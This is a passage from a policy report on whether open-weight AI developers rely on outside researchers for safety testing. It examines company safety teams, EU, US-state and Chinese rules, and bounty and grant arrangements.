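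Mistral's own safety work seems to have grown as its community shrank. Lambert and Brand found that by February 2026, European models, most of them Mistral's, made up a far smaller share of new modified versions than at their peak. If Mistral had been leaving safety work to the community, we would expect it to do more itself as the community moved away. But most people who modify models don't test their safety, and Mistral also gained business customers and came under new European rules during this period. Either the new customers or the new rules could explain the improvement on their own, so the pattern is only suggestive.

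Even less is known about DeepSeek. It reportedly had fewer than 200 employees when it released R1 in January 2025. The original documents did not discuss the model's safety, but the version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published eight months later did, after reviewers asked for more detail. In it, DeepSeek rates R1 by itself as moderately safe and its own online service, which also screens risky requests, as considerably safer. DeepSeek has therefore invested in a protection for its own service that people who download the weights don't get. A company that answers to Chinese regulators for its public service would have reason to do this whether or not it expected outsiders to protect everyone else.

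Alibaba has a large enough budget for safety work, and it has published a guard model and a usage policy, but it does not say how many people work on the safety of Qwen. In December 2024, DeepSeek and Alibaba were among 17 Chinese companies that signed voluntary commitments, which included red-teaming and setting up an organisational structure for safety. Neither has published staff numbers that would show whether it kept that promise, and no news outlet has reported that either company broke up a safety team. There is therefore no evidence that these two developers cut their safety teams, and it is not yet known whether they would have hired more safety staff without the open-source community.

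### Other reasons for the cuts

Competition explains much of Meta's record. In May 2025, as automated risk reviews were spreading through the company, Meta split its AI staff into a products team and a team for underlying models to release features faster, according to Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025). Allyn and Bond report that Meta judges product teams partly by how quickly they launch. Chan and Ortutay write that Meta has struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A company in that position has a motive to remove independent safety reviews, which can delay a launch whether or not the weights are public.

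Cost cutting is a weaker explanation. A Forrester analyst told TechTarget that the 2023 break-up fitted Meta's "year of efficiency", Zuckerberg's name for a round of savings, but Meta has since combined layoffs with heavy spending. Before the company-wide layoffs of May 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Meta planned to spend $125–145 billion that year, more than double its 2025 spending.

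Safety specialists cost little on that scale. Employing 100 of them at $500,000 each would cost $50 million, or 0.04% of $125 billion. Meta might still lose some of them in a layoff that affects every department, but saving money gives it little reason to single them out.

In TechTarget's article, Michael Bennett of Northeastern University suggested another explanation, that Meta might have expected new laws to matter more than an internal ethics team's advice. A company that thinks this way would move people from ethics to compliance, which is roughly what Meta did with its privacy staff in 2025. Lawmakers had written far fewer rules for open-weight models than for privacy, so a company with this attitude could understaff model safety even if it never considered the open-source community.

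Some developers also leave out safeguards because customers prefer models that refuse less. Arthur Mensch said Mistral had released an unrestricted model on purpose, and one AI service later paid for a version of a Mistral model with its safeguards removed. Customer demand can explain weak refusal training, but not a decision to skip tests for dangerous capabilities, since customers don't notice those tests and the tests don't make a model less useful. A developer that could afford such tests and skipped them is therefore more likely to be relying on outsiders for safety work than one that only has weak refusal training.

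### Closed developers cut teams too

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways to control AI systems much more capable than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members into other research groups. OpenAI said this would integrate safety more deeply into its research. Meta had given a similar reason six months earlier. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

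OpenAI's leading models were all closed then, so no outsider could download GPT-4 and carry on the team's work. Reliance on the open-source community therefore can't explain the break-up. Microsoft, which was building its products on OpenAI's closed models, had laid off its entire ethics and society team in March 2023, as TechTarget notes. These cases show that a company can break up a safety team without having a community to point to, but two cases are too few to show that closed developers cut as much as Meta did, and some may have expanded their teams.

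No document or statement so far shows Meta or Mistral dropping a safety task because outsiders would do it, though neither company would have much reason to publish such evidence. Meta dismantled a dedicated AI safety team in 2023 and has since weakened independent review of its products, mainly, it seems, to move faster. Mistral asked the community to help with guardrails it had not built.

Meta may soon provide better evidence. It has promised that its reports on frontier models will describe the time and resources it spent on evaluations, and that it will update a report when it opens the weights of a previously closed model. It is due to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. If Meta reports fewer hours of testing for the open release than for the closed one and refers to outside testers for the rest, that would be the first direct sign that outside testing is replacing its own.

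## Which rules and payments make outside work add to developers' own?

A developer can leave safety work to outsiders only if nobody requires it to do the work itself. In the earlier example, a developer that bore a fifth of the harm cut its effort from 1.4 units to 0.4 when outsiders supplied one unit, so the remaining harm stayed at 5.0. If the law required the developer to supply 1.4 units, the outsiders' unit would add to the developer's work and the harm would fall to 1.8.

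### The minimum in EU law

The EU's AI Act is one of the few binding laws with special rules for open-weight models. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025 (Mougan, Lahav and colleagues, 2026, *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*). Developers must prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

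According to Chae and colleagues, a free and open-source licence generally removes a developer's duties to inform companies that build on the model and to prepare documentation for regulators. The developer must still publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. The Swiss team that develops the open model Apertus publishes its summary on the European Commission's template, along with a document on its copyright policy, according to *Apertus 1.5* (2026).

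Some well-known open-weight models don't qualify for the exemption. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence that restricts use by very large companies isn't free and open-source. Llama doesn't qualify because its licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. GLM-5.3 probably doesn't either, because its licence requires a security review from large hosts.

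These basic duties do not include safety tests. The Act requires such tests only for models with systemic risk, which the open-source exemption does not cover. It presumes a model has systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, though the developer can dispute this and the Commission can add models below the threshold.

The developer of such a model must evaluate it, including by attacking it, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, though that protection matters only until it publishes the weights. Outsiders can carry out some of the tests, but the developer remains responsible for them and can't meet its duty to evaluate the model by publishing the weights and waiting for the community to test it.

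The threshold covers some models but not others that are at least as capable. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations to train Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, which is almost four times the threshold. DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 is built on, uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six calculations per parameter per token, its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, a third of the threshold. Unless the Commission intervenes, a developer that trains efficiently can publish a strong model without any legal duty to test it.

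A voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), describes one way to comply with the Act. Its safety chapter covers four dangers: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Besides testing the model themselves, companies that sign the code must bring in independent evaluators unless the model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. According to *Beyond the Binary*, the code encourages open-weight developers to focus on safeguards before release and on warning the companies that use the model, because nobody can monitor private copies. Mistral reportedly committed to the code. Meta refused to sign it in July 2025 but still has to obey the Act.

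### Modifiers and hosting platforms

Someone who modifies a model can take over the developer's legal role. Tse and colleagues describe the EU's test as whether the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The rough threshold in the Commission's guidelines is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

Hardly any model variant with its safeguards removed comes near the threshold of a third of the original computing power. Even the longest attack in O'Brien's study used only about 0.05%. The threshold may be sensible for a company that substantially rebuilds a model, but it leaves out the people who remove safeguards.

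| Who | Legal duty under the AI Act | What Tse and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Full duties if the model has systemic risk, few if it doesn't | Tests of hostile modification and a choice of release method |
| Modifier | The developer's duties, but only after a very large modification | Its own internal safety procedures |
| Hosting platform | No comparable duty to test the models it stores | Identity checks and monitoring of use |

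Tse and colleagues call platforms and the companies that run models the main remaining point of control after a model is released. They concede that nobody has settled who is responsible when someone modifies a model to cause harm.

Liability could push some of these parties to be more careful. A new EU directive on defective products applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but covers open-weight models that companies distribute commercially or build into paid products, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains. The paper predicts that cloud providers, hosts and fine-tuning services will face claims for foreseeable harm from missing safeguards. That risk gives hosts a reason to ask for the developer's test results before offering a model. But a victim can't easily sue an anonymous person who ran a version without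 safeguards at home.

### What regulators have enforced

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

No fine against an open-weight developer seems to have become public by late 2026. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, so the lack of public fines doesn't show that the rules are weak. But there is no evidence yet that the rules have made any open-weight developer do more safety work.

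The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model. For open weights, such an order would stop only official downloads, so the Act depends more than usual on what developers do before release.

### American states and China

California's law on frontier developers has applied since January 2026. It covers models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, ten times the EU threshold, and most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It makes no exception for open weights, and it counts letting others modify or copy a model as deploying it. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California allows 15 days in most cases. Neither deadline helps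 much with incidents involving private copies, because developers can report only the incidents they hear about.

California's law mainly requires disclosure. A large developer must state how far outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments. Over several releases, these disclosures could show whether the developer's own tests shrink as the outsiders' share grows. However, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 both fall well below the law's threshold, so there may be no such record for open-weight models until a much larger one is released.

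China's approach gives open-source communities their own role. National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity of SAC, a Chinese standards body, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* in September 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, the framework asks model providers and open-source communities to write shared rules, tell users about the risks and responsibilities that come with a downloaded model, and specify prohibited uses.

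The framework is non-binding guidance. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), expects regulators to use it as a yardstick and companies to follow it partly to earn users' trust. China's system also relies on developers' obligations, security assessments and outside testing, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

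The framework's shared tasks involve rules and warnings, which a community can help with. Sharing responsibility for the tests themselves would be riskier, because developers and the community could each wait for the other to run them. A regulator can inspect a company's staff and budget, but has no one to hold to a deadline in a community of volunteers.

### Who pays for the search, and who pays for the repair?

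Paying outsiders to find flaws can make a developer do more or less of its own testing, depending on who pays. Suppose a developer's own testers can find flaws for $4,000 each, and outsiders receive a $10,000 bounty for each flaw they find after release. If the developer pays the bounty, it saves $6,000 on each flaw its testers find first. If a foundation pays, the developer saves $4,000 on each flaw it leaves to outsiders.

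This assumes that outsiders would find every flaw. A developer that pays the bounty still saves money by searching first if outsiders would find more than 40% of the flaws. Below that share, waiting is cheaper, unless the harm from the remaining flaws also costs the developer money. Searching first doesn't reduce the payout in a contest with a fixed prize fund, like OpenAI's for gpt-oss-20b, because OpenAI pays $500,000 however many flaws outsiders find.

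Grants add most when they pay for work the developer wouldn't do. A grant for ordinary red-teaming may just save the developer money. *Beyond the Binary* recommends that funders find out which parts of an open release (weights, data or code) contribute most to real risks. A single developer would have little reason to pay for that research, since every competitor could use the results.

Computing credits let outsiders test models that are too large for their own machines. At $2 an hour per chip, renting the 13 chips needed to hold Kimi K2 costs about $4,400 a week before any fine-tuning. California's law also started the planning process for a public computing cluster, which could provide some of this capacity without making researchers depend on the company whose models they are testing.

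When Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, it offered open-source programmers free use of its models and free security audits, according to Inc. Russia. The offer helps programmers fix their own software and brings Z.AI new users, but it doesn't pay anyone to look for flaws in GLM-5.3.

Legal protection costs less than any of these measures. Many open-weight developers take part in flaw bounties, but Casper and colleagues report that some major ones don't consistently promise not to act against good-faith testers. Some use legal terms or technical obstacles to hinder tests of their safeguards. The EU code forbids its signatories to retaliate against independent evaluators who follow its rules, and normally lets a company delay publication of their findings by at most 30 business days. A developer has a strong reason to act on a finding that will be published regardless.

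An industry alliance can solve the problem of research benefits going to competitors by splitting the cost among them. If all 11 companies in the earlier example split the $1 million cost equally, each would pay about $91,000 and save at least $200,000. Any one of them would do even better by staying out and reading the results, so an alliance needs to reserve some benefits for members, such as early access to findings. The Open Secure AI Alliance has so far concentrated mostly on the software around models.

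Public institutes can afford the expensive tests, and they have no product to sell. But a developer that expects a government to test its model for biological risks may skip that test. A regulator could prevent this by requiring the developer to submit its own results before the institute begins, and by publishing both sets of results.

| Arrangement | Who pays for the search | Effect on the developer's own work | Who pays to correct the official weights |
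|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty from the developer | The developer, for each flaw | Encourages it to search first | The developer |
| Bounty from someone else | The sponsor | Encourages it to wait | The developer |
| Grants | Governments and foundations | Little on separate tasks, but may replace its work on the same ones | The developer |
| Computing credits | Cloud companies, developers or governments | Much the same as grants | The developer |
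| Legal protection | The testers or their employers | Raises the cost of ignoring a flaw | The developer |
| Industry alliance | The members | Makes joint research affordable, but members can still leave it to others | The developer, though members may share the cost of guard models |
| Public institute | Taxpayers | May replace its tests unless the law requires them | The developer |

The last column hardly varies, because only the developer can issue a corrected official model. None of these arrangements requires it to do so. Each can reduce the cost of finding a flaw to zero, but the developer may still prefer not to retrain its model. Payments therefore work best alongside a legal duty to act on outsiders' findings by a deadline before release.

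### Would duties stop companies from publishing weights?

If the law makes open release expensive, companies may stop doing it, and much of the outside work would stop too. *Model Panic*, from the American think tank R Street Institute, argues that policymakers should ask whether restricting access to a model controls a capability or only determines who can use it easily. R Street also warns that fear of open models is letting China gain ground. A European duty would do little good if people downloaded a similar model from a developer who ignored the duty.

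Meta may have had several reasons for withholding the Llama 4 licence in the EU, but the case shows that outside researchers can be left without a licence when a company wants to avoid a jurisdiction.

The usual reply is that duties can grow with a model's capability. EU law requires the regulator to scale them this way. Mougan and colleagues describe proportionality as a binding principle that limits how much testing the regulator can demand for a given purpose. Liability can also grow with capability. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a 2025 R Street proposal that would shield developers of low-risk open models, such as educational tools, from many claims over misuse by others. If duties grew with capability, most of the two million models on Hugging Face would need little or no testing.

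Most developers do far less than this voluntarily. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four evaluation practices suited to open weights and reviewed 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none. So even a modest duty would mean new work for most developers. Having many outside testers has not made these practices normal.

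DeepSeek has since adopted its own rules, which are stricter for more capable models, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*. The policy, published in December 2026, lets DeepSeek release the weights of any model weaker than the strongest existing open-weight model. To release a model that matches or beats that one, DeepSeek must analyze the most severe risks, apply strict safeguards, test the model with its guardrails removed, obtain explicit approval and consider a staged release. If the model is at the global frontier, DeepSeek must also show that the remaining risk is well within its safety limits, or keep the weights private.

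DeepSeek's policy weakens the claim that open-weight developers can't operate under such duties. But its lowest level depends on what competitors have released. If another company publishes a dangerous model, DeepSeek can publish a slightly weaker one without the extra tests. A law could avoid this by basing the levels on what a model can do, such as how much it helps a novice make a pathogen.

Graduated duties would still keep some models closed, and *Beyond the Binary* accepts that the most capable ones may never be safe to publish. CFG, the think tank behind it, argues elsewhere that a single serious misuse incident could lead to restrictions that endanger openness altogether, as accidents did for nuclear power. For models too risky to publish, *Beyond the Binary* suggests giving weights only to verified researchers, the way UK Biobank shares medical data. University and institute staff,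 who seem to do most of the well-known outside work, could continue under this system, but volunteers without an institution to vouch for them would probably lose access.
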